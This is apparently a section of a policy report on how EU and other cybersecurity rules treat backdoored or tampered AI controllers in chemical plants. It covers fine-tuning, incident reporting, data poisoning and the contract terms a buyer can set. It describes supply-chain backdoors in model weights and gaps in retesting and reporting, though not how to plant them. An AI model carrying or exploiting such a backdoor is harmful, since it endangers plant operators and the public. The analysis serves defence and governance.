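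According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, software the user installs is a product under the act, while software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses is not. However, the act covers remote processing that the manufacturer provides and that a product needs in order to work. A device in the plant that gets its valve positions from the vendor's cloud would therefore probably be covered, along with the policy in the cloud, but a website that only displays recommendations would probably not be. A cloud company that rents out computers for training is a service provider covered by a separate EU directive.

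### When fine-tuning makes somebody a manufacturer

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, fine-tuning is a substantial modification if it affects whether the product meets the security requirements or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. The product's compliance then needs checking again. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission issues first draft guidance* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, the law treats the modified product as newly placed on the market, and whoever makes or commissions the change becomes its manufacturer.

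An integrator that fine-tuned a column controller and sold the result could thus take on all of a manufacturer's duties. It is less clear whether a plant that fine-tunes for itself would. The word "commissions" suggests that even hiring an integrator could make the plant a manufacturer. However, the act's preamble ties the rule on software changes to versions made available on the market, and a plant that keeps the controller for its own use doesn't sell it.

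Routine fine-tuning will probably fall outside the rule. The preamble describes a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and a supplier that sells a controller for on-site adaptation presumably foresees it. The intended purpose also stays the same, because the policy still runs a distillation column. If so, the act does not require anyone to retest the controller after fine-tuning unless the person who fine-tunes it concludes that the security risk has increased, and a hidden backdoor gives them no reason to conclude that.

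The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the EU Cyber Resilience Act to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026*, 2026).

### Reporting a tampered controller

A manufacturer that learns of a severe security incident must warn the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, send them fuller information within 72 hours, and inform the affected users. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who compromises the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates. A swapped weights file would very likely qualify too, even if a weight isn't malicious code, because the definition also covers harm to the integrity of important functions. The duties also apply to older products. If they had existed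 in 2014, the suppliers that unknowingly distributed Havex would have had to warn their customers themselves.

This works for a compromised supplier that discovers the problem, but a dishonest supplier would have to report itself. Integrators, operators and researchers may also report voluntarily. If they report a severe incident or an actively exploited vulnerability, the response team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. This is usually sensible because the manufacturer has to fix the fault, but a supplier that planted the backdoor would learn that somebody had found it.

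The act mentions data poisoning only for high-risk AI systems, a category defined in the EU's separate AI law. Manufacturers of these systems must consider attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how a system behaves. That wording covers an outsider who poisons a dataset but not a company that tampers with its own product. It may or may not cover an employee who misuses legitimate access.

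The table compares the rules on the three matters that are most important for a backdoor.

| Rules | Binding? | Model weights | Training records | Retesting after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-4-1 and 62443-2-4 | If a contract or regulator requires them | Only through general rules on files and components | No specific requirement | Only through general rules on changes |
| CISA and partners, December 2025 | No | "Models", with no mention of weights | Asks about the model's supply chain, not its training | Continuous validation, no set test after fine-tuning |
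| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mostly from 11 December 2027 | As part of a product | No specific requirement | After a substantial modification |

An operator can set stricter security requirements than the rules do, and the European Union explicitly allows any buyer, public or private, to do so for its own purchases. A contract for the column's controller could require the supplier to provide the original weights, the name and version of any open model it started from, and the training logs, and the integrator to provide the fine-tuning data and settings. Suppliers will probably resist sharing the logs, which may contain other customers' data or reveal how they train. An independent laboratory could hold the logs under a confidentiality agreement and open them only if the controller misbehaved. A plant buying a single controller may not have enough bargaining power to get even that, but a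 large chemical company or a group of smaller ones might.
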